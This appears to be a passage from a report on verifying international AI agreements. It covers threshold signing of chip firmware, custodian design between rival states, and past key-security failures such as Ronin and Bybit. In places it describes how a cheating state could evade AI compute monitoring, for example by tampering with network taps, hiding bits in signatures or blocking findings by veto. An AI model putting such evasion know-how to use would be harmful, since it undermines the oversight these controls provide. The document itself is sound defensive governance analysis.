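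Threshold signing has two other limits for hardware that stays in use for years. A large enough quantum computer could break FROST, as it could any Schnorr signature, so a regime could not safely fuse such a key permanently into its chips. The finished signature also does not show which custodians made it, so if k of them secretly signed doctored firmware, investigators could not identify them from it. *Accountability for Misbehavior in Threshold Decryption via Threshold Traitor Tracing*, by Boneh, Partap and Rotem, studies a similar problem with shared decryption keys, where k holders can sell a working key that reveals nothing about who sold it and so profit without risk. Separate signatures from separate keys, like the vendor's and owner's signatures on Caliptra firmware, at least show whose keys were used.

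### Creating the key and replacing a custodian

Whoever runs the dealer's computer is a human single point of failure. In the key generation that Connolly and colleagues describe, the dealer who draws the line must choose its numbers at random, keep them secret and then delete them. A dealer who kept a copy could sign alone for as long as the key was in use.

Custodians can instead act as dealers for one another. *REACTIVE*, a study by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira of the trustees who hold the keys in electronic elections, describes the method. Each custodian draws a random line and privately sends every other custodian the line's height at the recipient's position. Everyone then adds up the numbers they hold.

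| | Height for custodian 1 | Height for custodian 2 | Height for custodian 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodian 1's line (4 at zero) | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Custodian 2's line (9 at zero) | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Custodian 3's line (5 at zero) | 2 | 10 | 7 |
| Final share, after wrapping at 11 | 10 | 2 | 5 |

These are the same shares as before. The three hidden numbers add up to 18, which wraps to 7, but nobody has calculated that sum. The custodians also publish commitments to their lines, so each recipient can check that the numbers they received are consistent.

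The basic version of this procedure is safe only if enough custodians are honest. Otherwise, a dishonest custodian can wait until the others have published their commitments, then choose values that make the group's public key match a secret the custodian already knows. Benaloh and colleagues demonstrate this attack on a 3-of-3 scheme with two dishonest custodians, where all of the honest custodian's checks succeed. The election system Belenios relied on a published security proof that overlooked the problem, but its designers had added a further check that prevented the attack. Custodians can also prevent it by committing to their values before anyone reveals theirs, or by proving that they know the corresponding secrets.

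The procedure is also hard to run. A general k-of-n scheme needs several rounds of private messages and far more code than a scheme in which every later use of the key requires all n custodians. Software for the all-n scheme can be about a dozen lines long, and an expert can review it during the ceremony. Each custodian also has to know which encryption key belongs to which colleague. If one office vouches for all the keys, its staff might be able to impersonate custodians and collect their shares. Custodians can avoid this by meeting in person to compare keys.

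When a custodian leaves, nobody can be sure that their share is gone. Shamir pointed out that the remaining holders can make it useless by changing their own shares without changing the secret. They draw random lines that are zero at position zero, and each holder adds the lines' heights at their own position to their share. Suppose custodian 3 leaves and the new lines together have a slope of 4. Custodian 1 adds 4 and now holds 3, and custodian 2 adds 8 and now holds 10. Together they still recover 7, since 2 × 3 − 10 = −4, which wraps to 7. Combining custodian 3's old share of 5 with custodian 1's new share would give 2 instead of 7. A similar procedure gives a share to a replacement, and until then both remaining custodians must be available.

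Refreshing the shares leaves the public key unchanged, so millions of chips would not have to be updated with a new one, as DNS software had to be in October 2026. It also hinders a thief who steals shares one at a time, because shares from different periods can't be combined. But old shares from the same period still can be. If custodian 1 had kept a copy of the old share, 10, custodians 1 and 3 could recover the key years later. Signing devices should therefore delete old shares automatically, and a regime that suspects k people kept theirs needs a new key.

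### Choosing k and n

The table extends the earlier example in which each custodian has a 5% chance of being corrupt and a 5% chance of being unavailable when a signature is due. It assumes that custodians fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of misuse | Chance of a blocked signature |
|---|---|---|
| One holder | 5% | 5% |
| 1-of-3 (three complete copies of the key) | 14.3% | 0.0125% |
| 3-of-3 | 0.0125% | 14.3% |
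| 2-of-3 | 0.725% | 0.725% |
| 3-of-5 | 0.116% | 0.116% |
| 3-of-7 | 0.376% | 0.0006% |
| 5-of-9 | 0.003% | 0.003% |

A 2-of-3 scheme lowers the risks of key loss and key theft to about a seventh of what they are with a single holder, and a 3-of-5 scheme lowers them to about a fortieth. Shamir recommended schemes like these, in which the total number of shares is one less than twice the number needed to recover the key. In a 3-of-5 scheme, if two shares are destroyed and a thief steals copies of two of the other three, the owners can still recover the key but the thief cannot.

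The 3-of-7 row favours availability and matches the number of officers needed to activate the DNS root key's HSM. The right balance depends on the key. A regime could wait a week for a root key that it uses four times a year, but not for an urgent firmware repair. An absent custodian delays one signature, but permanent losses are worse. If fewer than k shares survive, the key is gone, and chips that trust only that key could never accept another update.

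The table counts only signatures blocked by absence, but a corrupt custodian might also refuse to sign. If every corrupt custodian refused, the chance of a blocked signature would rise from 0.725% to 2.7% in the 2-of-3 scheme, and from 0.116% to 0.8% in the 3-of-5 scheme. In a k-of-n scheme, any n − k + 1 custodians can block a signature by refusing, which becomes a political issue when rival states divide the shares.

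### Custodians who depend on the same people

Independence among custodians matters more than the exact choice of k and n. Suppose a single event, such as a government order or a compromised supplier, has a 1% chance of corrupting every custodian at once. The chance of misuse in the 3-of-5 scheme then rises from 0.116% to about 1.1%. Moving to 5-of-9 reduces it only to 1.0% and adds four custodians to vet and equip.

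Election officials have used divided keys for years, so elections provide good evidence of how custodians work in practice. The officials use the keys to decrypt votes rather than to sign, but the custodians' position is much the same. Benaloh and colleagues conclude that real trustees rarely have the tools or expertise to act independently. Many use devices that the election's organisers supply and press the buttons they are told to press.

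In Franklin County, Idaho, ordinary citizens served as trustees in the 2022 general election. Their devices had the software already installed, and each needed its trustee's fingerprint. Afterwards, the election administrator kept the devices in safes, along with memory sticks containing copies of the keys. The copies protected the count if a device broke, but anyone who could open the safes might have been able to use the keys without the trustees.

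At the Belgian university UCLouvain, organisers gave trustees laptops without hard disks or network connections, and outside experts supervised the software. This made it harder to smuggle a key out, but trustees who could not read the code had to trust the experts. Swiss Post, which runs an internet voting system for Swiss elections, generates four keys on four computers, each running a different operating system, so that one software flaw is less likely to expose all the keys. Several expert teams operate the computers, but they all seem to work under Swiss Post's authority. The cantons that organise the elections hold further keys, which may add independence if the cantons don't get all their equipment and software from Swiss Post.

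Election organisers also have an incentive to weaken the division of keys. If a volunteer loses a key, voters will probably blame the organisers, so they are tempted to keep copies of every key. An AI verification agency would have the same incentive, since a lost share could halt an honest prover's data centres. Whoever held a hidden set of copies could then sign alone, even in a 3-of-5 scheme.

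### The IACR's lost key

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the leading academic society for cryptographers, held an online election for three directors and four officers from 17 October to 16 November 2025. Decrypting the result required keys held by three separate trustees. Two supplied their part, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* reports that the IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake". The association voided the election.

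Lack of expertise was clearly not the cause, since Yung had helped develop the theory of refreshing shares in 1991. The IACR wanted to ensure that no two trustees could read the votes, and chose an arrangement in which any one of them could block the count by accident. *The IACR Can't Decrypt with Matt Bernhard* (2025), an episode of the security specialists' podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, explains that the Helios voting software did not support schemes in which fewer than all the trustees could decrypt the result.

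Benaloh and colleagues describe a simple workaround in which three trustees sit round a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees then hold all three keys between them, so the arrangement becomes 2-of-3 without any change to the software.

The IACR reran the election from 21 November to 20 December. It adopted a 2-of-3 scheme and written procedures for handling keys, and replaced Yung, who had resigned as a trustee. heise online's *WTF* says the change slightly weakens security, since any two trustees can now collude. A commenter on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) suggested five trustees with a threshold of three, which would still require three people to collude but allow two to lose their keys.

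The IACR could repeat its vote within weeks, but a lost firmware key would be much harder to replace. Custodians in an AI verification regime should therefore prove regularly that they still have their key shares, as the holders of the DNS recovery shares do once a year.

### Ronin: five keys under one company's control

Ronin is a blockchain, a shared digital ledger, built for the online game Axie Infinity. In early 2022, moving money out of it required signatures from five of its nine validators, the computers that approved transactions. This is the same k-of-n rule used in secret sharing, except that each validator had its own complete key. If the validators had been independent and each had carried a 5% risk, the chance of misuse would have been 0.003%.

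Sky Mavis, the company behind the game, ran four of the nine. A fifth belonged to the Axie DAO, an organisation linked to the game. In November 2021 the DAO let Sky Mavis sign on its behalf to help with a surge of users. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. Sky Mavis, or anyone who broke into its systems, could therefore still produce all five signatures.

Thieves did so on 23 March 2022. According to Forkast, they took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar. UPI (2022) reported that the FBI put the loss at $620 million and attributed the theft to Lazarus Group and APT38, hackers linked to the North Korean government. US authorities later recovered about $30 million of the stolen funds, according to OCCRP's *U.S. Recovers $30M from North Korea-linked Crypto Heist*.

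Shamir's paper describes how to create such an imbalance on purpose. A company using a 3-of-n scheme can give its president three shares so that the president can sign alone. Ronin ended up with the same imbalance through convenience and a forgotten permission. This could also happen in an AI regime if a custodian on leave lent a share to a colleague, or if two of the organisations holding shares merged. The regime's managers should count blocs of shares under common control rather than individual custodians, and recount them whenever someone changes jobs or delegates a task.

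After the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold to eight of nine. An attacker who captured all four of the company's validators would then have needed four more. But if each validator had a 5% chance of being offline, the chance of a blocked withdrawal would have risen from 0.003% to about 7%. Spreading the keys among more organisations would have reduced the risk of theft without making blocked withdrawals more likely.

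### Bybit: honest signers and a false screen

On 21 February 2025, thieves stole about $1.5 billion in ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit without taking any signer's keys. The ether was in a wallet that required several authorised people to approve each transfer. Using software from a supplier called Safe, the signers approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the ether went to the thieves. Five days later, the FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

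Safe reported that the attackers had compromised a Safe developer's computer. Investigators working for Bybit found no sign that anyone had broken into the exchange's own systems. Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive and one of the signers, said all the signers had seen the correct address on their screens. But they signed a different transaction, which gave the attackers control of the wallet.

Every signer was authorised and, as far as anyone has shown, honest. The threshold protected Bybit against a stolen key or a corrupt employee, but all the signers relied on the same supplier to show them what they were signing. This made a developer who held no key a single point of failure. Adding signers would not have helped, because they would have seen the same false information.

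The DNS ceremony handles this better because a Verisign representative reads out the file's fingerprint from a separate copy. Bybit's signers could have made a similar check by decoding the transaction with software from a different source. That takes time and skill, and people who approve transfers regularly may stop doing it, as nurses do with double checks.

### Separate devices and separate views

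Connolly and colleagues let each application define a valid message, but recommend that signers check each message before signing it. For AI firmware, each custodian's organisation could load the fingerprint of its own build into the custodian's signing device. The device would then calculate the fingerprint of the file the coordinator sent, and sign only if the two matched. This is possible because FROST normally works on the whole message. If the coordinator sent only a hash to save time, the custodians would be relying on the coordinator's calculation.

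The devices should also come from different suppliers. Suppose each supplier has an independent 1% chance a year of a compromise that makes its devices approve false files. If all three custodians in a 2-of-3 scheme use the same supplier, the chance of a false signature from this cause is 1% a year. With three suppliers, two would have to be compromised, and the chance falls to about 0.03%. The custodians might also notice a single compromised device, because its owner would approve a file that the other two had rejected.

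Software from separate suppliers must work together, and a public specification helps. Connolly and colleagues' specification includes worked test values that programmers can use to check that their software is compatible. But Knight and Leveson's experiment showed that separately written programs often fail on the same difficult cases, so the real risk would probably be higher than 0.03%. Several suppliers may also use the same chips or cryptographic code.

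For elections, Benaloh and colleagues suggest instead replacing most of the human trustees' work with secure hardware from several manufacturers. Each device would hold a key share, log every decryption and publish a signed record of its actions. The devices would carry out any request from the administrator, so protection depends on outsiders reading the records afterwards. This is less attractive for AI verification because the verifier may distrust the manufacturers whose attestations support the records.

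Custodians can do threshold signing with FROST over a public network as long as they can authenticate one another's messages, so they could approve an urgent firmware repair from their own countries instead of waiting weeks for a key ceremony. Remote signing would give less protection, because the other custodians couldn't see that one of them was under guard or that someone else was using that custodian's device. A regime could limit remote signing to emergency repairs that expire after a few weeks unless a full ceremony confirms them.

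If licences must be signed every second, people have no time to review each one, so servers run by separate organisations would have to hold the key shares. Each server would check every request against its own copy of the chip register. An administrator who wanted to license a hidden data centre would then need accomplices in other organisations, or a false entry in enough copies of the register. If all the copies came from one database, its administrator could still put a false entry in all of them.

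Managers could test custodians with occasional false requests, much like the planted seals for inspectors. Each false request should go to fewer than k custodians, so that careless approvals can't produce a valid signature.

These precautions matter more for firmware than for money, because theft is easier to notice than tampering. The Ronin theft was visible on a public ledger, yet its operators did not report it until 29 March, six days later. Tampering with firmware leaves no missing funds, so the verifier might not find out until someone re-examined the code.

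## How can rival states share control without trusting each other's staff?

An American and a Chinese custodian have little reason to cheat together, but either can stop the work by refusing to sign. Adding more custodians from the same two countries does not help, because each government can order all its custodians to refuse. Researchers have mostly left this problem for later. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), an overview of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement.

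### Counting shares by bloc

Suppose two rival states split the key used to approve firmware for monitoring devices. Each state's custodians hold b shares and neutral custodians hold m, for a total of n = 2b + m, and any k shares are enough to sign. A cautious design assumes that each state's custodians act as a bloc on their government's orders.

Suppose two rival states each hold b shares of a signing key, other parties hold m shares, and a signature requires k shares. Neither state can sign alone if k is greater than b. If one state's custodians all refuse to sign, b + m shares remain, so neither state can block a signature alone if k is at most b + m. Both protections together therefore require b < k ≤ b + m.

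Without neutrals, m is zero and no value of k meets both conditions. If k is at most b, either state can sign anything on its own. If k is greater than b, each state has a veto. Better cryptography can't change this, because it follows from counting the shares.

States that choose a mutual veto still have to protect it against individual defectors. If each state has three custodians and any four of the six can sign, one state needs to recruit only one of its rival's custodians to bypass the veto. Requiring five of six raises that to two, but then any two absences prevent signing. A better design would give each state its own key, held by its three custodians under a 2-of-3 scheme, and make devices require both states' signatures. A state would still have to recruit two of its rival's custodians, but signing could continue with one custodian absent from each side.

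Secret sharing can also build such rules into a single key. *Nuclear Command and Control*, a textbook chapter, gives the example of a weapon that any two cabinet ministers, any three generals, or one minister and two generals could unlock.

### Why one neutral custodian is not enough

With one neutral, k must be b + 1, and the neutral decides every dispute. That makes the neutral a human single point of failure. A state that bribes this person can sign despite its rival's objections, and if the neutral falls ill, each state has a veto again.

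Suppose the regime must withstand t neutrals who are corrupt or absent. A state with t neutrals on its side must not be able to sign, so k has to be at least b + t + 1. If one state refuses and t neutrals are missing, the others must still be able to sign, so k can be at most b + m − t. k can meet both conditions only if m is at least 2t + 1.

The scheme therefore needs three neutrals to withstand one of them being bad. With two custodians for each state (b = 2), three neutrals (m = 3) and one bad neutral (t = 1), k = 4 and n = 7.

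| Custodians willing to sign | Shares | Can they sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Both Americans | 2 | No |
| Both Americans and one neutral | 3 | No |
| Both Americans and two neutrals | 4 | Yes, even if China objects |
| Both Americans and both Chinese | 4 | Yes, without any neutral |
| All three neutrals | 3 | No |

In a dispute, the neutrals work like a 2-of-3 scheme, because the state that wants to sign needs two of the three. At the 5% risk per person used earlier, that state has about a 0.7% chance of corrupting at least two.

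Each state needs two custodians for this to work well. With only one each, k would be 3, so the three neutrals could sign against the wishes of both states, and the two states could not sign without a neutral even if they agreed. Rivals are unlikely to accept that. In general, b must be at least t + 1, so withstanding two bad neutrals would take five neutrals and three custodians for each state, or 11 people with a threshold of six.

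The seven-person scheme can tolerate few absences or recruited neutrals during a dispute. If China refuses to sign and one American and one neutral are absent, the remaining three people are too few to sign. If each state has secretly recruited one neutral, the third neutral decides the outcome, as in a scheme with a single neutral.

### When a veto protects the cheat

A veto is reasonable if it is safe to leave things as they are. If one state objects to new monitoring firmware, the devices can keep running the version that both have approved. But either state must be able to report a violation alone, because if both had to sign, the accused state would refuse and nobody would hear of it.

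| Act | What happens if one state blocks it | Suitable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Routine firmware change | The approved version stays in use | Both states must agree |
| Certifying a new monitoring device | The device stays out of service | Both states must agree |
| Urgent security repair | A known flaw stays open | Four of seven, including neutrals |
| Suspending a key that may be stolen | The thief can go on using it | Either state may suspend it for a few days, then four of seven decide |
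| Shutting down a prover's chips | A violation may continue | Four of seven, after examining the evidence |
| Reporting a violation | The violation stays hidden | Either state alone |

The alert system that the United States and China discussed in September 2026 belongs in the last row. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) describes a proposal for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that threaten national security. Such a system would be useless if a warning needed the recipient's consent.

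The rule for shutting down chips needs to be stricter than the rule for reporting, because a state could use a false accusation to cripple its rival's AI industry. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. They also describe a design in which the prover's own chips grant the licences, so the verifier could report a suspicious licence but not withhold a legitimate one.

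The rules for certifying a device and suspending a key are harder to settle. A state could refuse to certify replacements until so many taps had broken that monitoring stopped. The agreement could therefore require a prover to switch off any chips that can't be monitored, so that it would lose computing power by blocking replacements.

### Simmons's solution for treaty data

If only one state reports a violation, it needs evidence that it could not have invented. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for nuclear test bans. A sensor on the territory of one state (the host) would send data to another state (the monitor). The host might alter the data to hide a test, and the monitor might forge data to accuse the host.

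Simmons's *A Natural Taxonomy for Digital Information Authentication Schemes* describes a common American military method in which the sender and receiver held matching sealed packets containing a secret code. The sender added the code to a message and encrypted both. Anyone with access to a packet could make a fraudulent message look genuine, so two people had to guard the packets together. This method may be good enough between allies, but it fails between rivals because the receiver has everything needed to forge a message from the sender.

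Public-key signatures let a state check data without being able to forge it, because the state holds only the public key. A Sandia paper, *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, recommended them for treaties in which many states check the same sensors. But whoever holds the private key can still forge data or disown genuine data. *Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a treaty partner might reject a message by claiming that a defector had leaked the key.

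Simmons (1988), in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy*, therefore linked two or more authentication channels, one from each party. With present-day signatures, the idea could work like this for a network tap in a Chinese data centre:

1. The tap records a fingerprint of the traffic.
2. A module supplied by the United States signs the fingerprint.
3. A module supplied by China signs the fingerprint and the American signature.
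4. A module from a third country signs all of it.

A forger would need all three keys. Each party needs to trust only its own module, because nobody can change the record without invalidating that module's signature. If China published its own key to cast doubt on an embarrassing record, the other two signatures would remain valid. No party has to keep the data secret from the others, so China can read everything that leaves its territory. An outside arbiter can confirm that the record is authentic, unless all the parties have colluded.

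The scheme is much stronger against forgery than the seven-person scheme, in which four people are enough to commit it. But it does not stop a state from blocking a check. China could cut the power to the tap, and the United States would know only that records were missing.

The result solves only part of the problem, although Simmons called it a complete technical solution. It assumes that the data-collection system exists and works, and that a cheat can attack only its output. If someone had altered a seismometer to record weaker tremors, every party would sign the false reading. Likewise, if the prover had sent the forbidden traffic through another cable, a tap would produce correctly signed records of innocent traffic.

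Signatures can also leak secrets. Simmons noticed this in a plan from the Carter years, under which the United States would have moved 100 missiles among 1,000 silos so that the Soviet Union could not tell which ones to attack. A Soviet sensor in each silo would have signed only whether the silo held a missile. But many signature methods, including threshold signing with FROST, use a fresh random number for each signature. A device can try different numbers until part of the signature encodes a hidden message, and ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000.

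ScienceBlogs (2018) mentions a reader who doubts Simmons's account of the treaty negotiations, which Simmons wrote about 20 years after the discovery. Hiding data in signatures works whether or not that history is accurate. A tap that hid ten bits in each signature could leak a 256-bit encryption key in 26 signatures. The remedy is a signature method that allows only one valid signature for each message, which leaves no room for hidden data.

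A later American device, the Red Box, lets the host examine data before they leave. According to *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data*, it uses both secret and public keys, checks that the data come from authentic equipment, and signs them. The host then removes any secrets and forwards the rest. The design is meant to keep the monitor confident that the remaining data are authentic. In an AI regime, the two sides would still have to agree on what the host may remove, because otherwise a prover could redact evidence of a violation.

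### Who gets to inspect the device last?

Nuclear inspectors have to trust the measuring device itself, a problem Simmons left aside. MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012), in *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, divide this problem in two. The host certifies that the device will not reveal secrets about the host's weapons or facilities. The monitor authenticates the device, which means gaining enough confidence that its results are true.

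To protect the host's secrets, the device has an information barrier, a combination of hardware, software and procedures that keeps the detailed measurements inside. The device reports only whether the object has an agreed property, such as containing more than a certain quantity of nuclear material. But the barrier also hides information the monitor would need to check the device, which makes it harder to detect one that always reports "yes" regardless of what it measures.

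Both sides want to examine the device in private just before use, because whoever has it last could alter it. The three Los Alamos researchers propose a way round this:

1. The two sides design the device together, and each keeps an identical reference copy.
2. The host inspects several copies and certifies them.
3. The monitor picks one copy at random for the inspection and at least one more to take home. Both sides seal the rest as spares.
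4. The monitor takes its copy apart and compares it with the agreed design.
5. Both sides test the selected device at the host's site.
6. They use it for the inspection.

The host never has to let the monitor open the device that will measure the weapon, because the monitor learns about that device from an identical one.

Suppose the host offers ten copies, and the monitor randomly picks one to use and another to take home and take apart. If the host has tampered with all ten, the monitor will discover it, provided it can recognise the tampering. The host does better by tampering with only five. The monitor then has a 50% chance of taking home an altered copy and discovering the fraud. The host succeeds only if the monitor uses an altered copy and takes home a clean one, which happens 28% of the time. If the monitor takes three copies apart, the host's best choice is to tamper with two, and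 its chance of success falls to 13%.

Random selection should work better for AI, because a data centre might need thousands of taps and a prover might have to alter many of them to hide a large training run. If the prover altered 50 of 10,000 taps and the verifier took apart 500 chosen at random, the verifier would have about a 92% chance of finding at least one altered tap. This would destroy the 500 taps, which is affordable if they are cheap. The verifier must choose the taps after the prover can no longer swap them, and guard them until they reach the laboratory.

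Such guarding is difficult in a building the host controls. MacArthur and colleagues warn that random selection can become cumbersome and expensive, and say that how it works in practice is not well understood. They also assume that both parties are committed to the agreement, so their procedure is better evidence of how sincere rivals could reassure each other than of how to catch a determined cheat.

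Conference slides by MacArthur and colleagues rule out secret keys and "black boxes", meaning parts that one side supplies and the other does not fully understand. This creates another difficulty for AI monitoring, because a tap that signs its records needs a secret key. The parties could resolve this by having the tap generate its key only after both have inspected and sealed the device, so that no official ever holds a copy.

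### Mutually vetted devices and separate ones

RAND's proposal for AI monitoring resembles the Los Alamos procedure. Baker and colleagues suggest that all parties use the same simple, open-source designs, which they might develop jointly. The prover would oversee manufacturing, scan the devices, take a random sample apart and limit what they can transmit. The verifier would rely on its own supply chains, similar vetting and regular inspections of sealed enclosures.

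The computers that analyse the data are harder to vet because they are more complex. RAND considers putting them in a small computing centre away from the prover's site. The verifier would supply the machines and have its own staff run them, so that it could trust the results. The prover's staff would control everything that entered or left the building, to keep the prover's secrets inside.

Cankaya at MIRI is more pessimistic about vetting and advises researchers to give low priority to processors that two rivals could both trust. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer could sabotage a chip by altering tiny amounts of chemicals in its silicon without changing its visible layout, and even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal this. Nuclear arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely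 simple chips. If Cankaya is right, taking devices apart would catch crude tampering but miss the best attacks.

In Cankaya's design, each side trusts only its own processors, and both sides inspect only simple optical parts. One of these is a splitter, made by fusing glass fibres, which sends copies of a signal to both sides. When the verifier's tap sends out a fingerprint, the prover receives a copy and recalculates the fingerprint to check that the tap has sent nothing else. The prover's equipment then retransmits the signal to remove any message hidden in its timing or light. A second splitter returns a copy to the verifier, which checks that the prover has not changed the fingerprint.

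This removes the need to trust the other side's chips, but it also gives each side a veto over findings. The computers that analyse the evidence must agree before they release a result, so a dishonest prover could block a finding by making its computer disagree. In Cankaya's design, a disagreement itself triggers an investigation, but the design doesn't settle how that investigation would work. The parties would also have to tolerate some technical faults, so a prover might be able to suppress a few genuine findings by blaming the disagreements on faults. The agreement should therefore let the verifier announce every disagreement without the prover's consent, even if it can't reveal the data.

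The 2026 Safe AI Forum paper, by Shih and colleagues, is less specific about devices. Its American and Chinese contributors discuss how the two countries could develop verification methods through research that both trust, and say that finding acceptable arrangements will take more testing and work with governments and industry. Joint research would give each side engineers who understand the equipment well enough to object to a bad design. But engineers who worked only from a shared design might miss the same flaws, so each state should also have a separate team that tries to break the devices.

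### Who could be neutral?

Neutral custodians could come from third countries, an international agency or scientific bodies. Three officials from one country, or three employees of one agency, would count as one neutral custodian because they would be a bloc. An agency might hold one share and leave the others to people from two unconnected countries.

The Korean armistice of 1953 shows how rivals can undermine neutral supervision when they choose the supervisors. The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to help supervise the armistice, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. A country counted as neutral if its combat forces had not fought in Korea. The four countries often split two against two. After the communist governments in Poland and Czechoslovakia fell, North Korea forced out the Czech delegation in 1993 and the Polish one in 1995.

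An AI agreement would have the same problem if each side chose one neutral and they chose the third together, since the third might decide every dispute. The parties could instead list 15 candidates from different countries, let each side strike out up to four, and draw three of the rest at random. Neither side could then be sure of placing a friend among the neutrals. The limit of four would also prevent a state from emptying the list, as it could with an unlimited right to refuse inspectors.

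Rival states could still put pressure on neutral custodians through the custodians' own governments. Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that the United States was restricting exports of advanced AI chips to more than a dozen countries. A government that wanted such chips might press a custodian to vote with Washington, and one that depended on trade with China might press for a vote with Beijing. Both rivals could also make offers to the custodians directly. Long, non-renewable terms, legal immunity and a guaranteed pension would make custodians less dependent on favours, but would not protect a custodian whose family a state had threatened.

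Keeping votes secret would help a little. If the Americans obtained a threshold signature over China's objection, China would know that at least two of the three neutrals had helped, but not which ones. But secrecy also protects a corrupt neutral. *Nuclear Command and Control* mentions using several arbitrators so that no one has to trust any single arbitrator, and the victim of an unfair ruling can expose the arbitrator who made it. Exposing an arbitrator requires someone to know how each one ruled. A regime could keep sealed voting records and open them only after a dispute or a suspected bribe.

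Neutrals also need evidence of their own. Acton (2014) argues that international verification bodies have the legitimacy to carry out inspections, while national intelligence agencies are better at finding the first signs of secret activity. Sharing that intelligence is controversial. An honest neutral who knew only what Washington or Beijing chose to share could still reach the wrong decision. The neutrals should have their own analysts and direct access to the signed records, and hear from both sides before voting on an accusation.

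Setting up such a body could take a long time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that the nuclear regime took decades to build and still has significant gaps, while rapid AI progress puts pressure on governments to move faster. Until the United States and China trust a set of neutrals, they could start with two national keys and a mutual veto over firmware, as long as each remains free to report what it finds.
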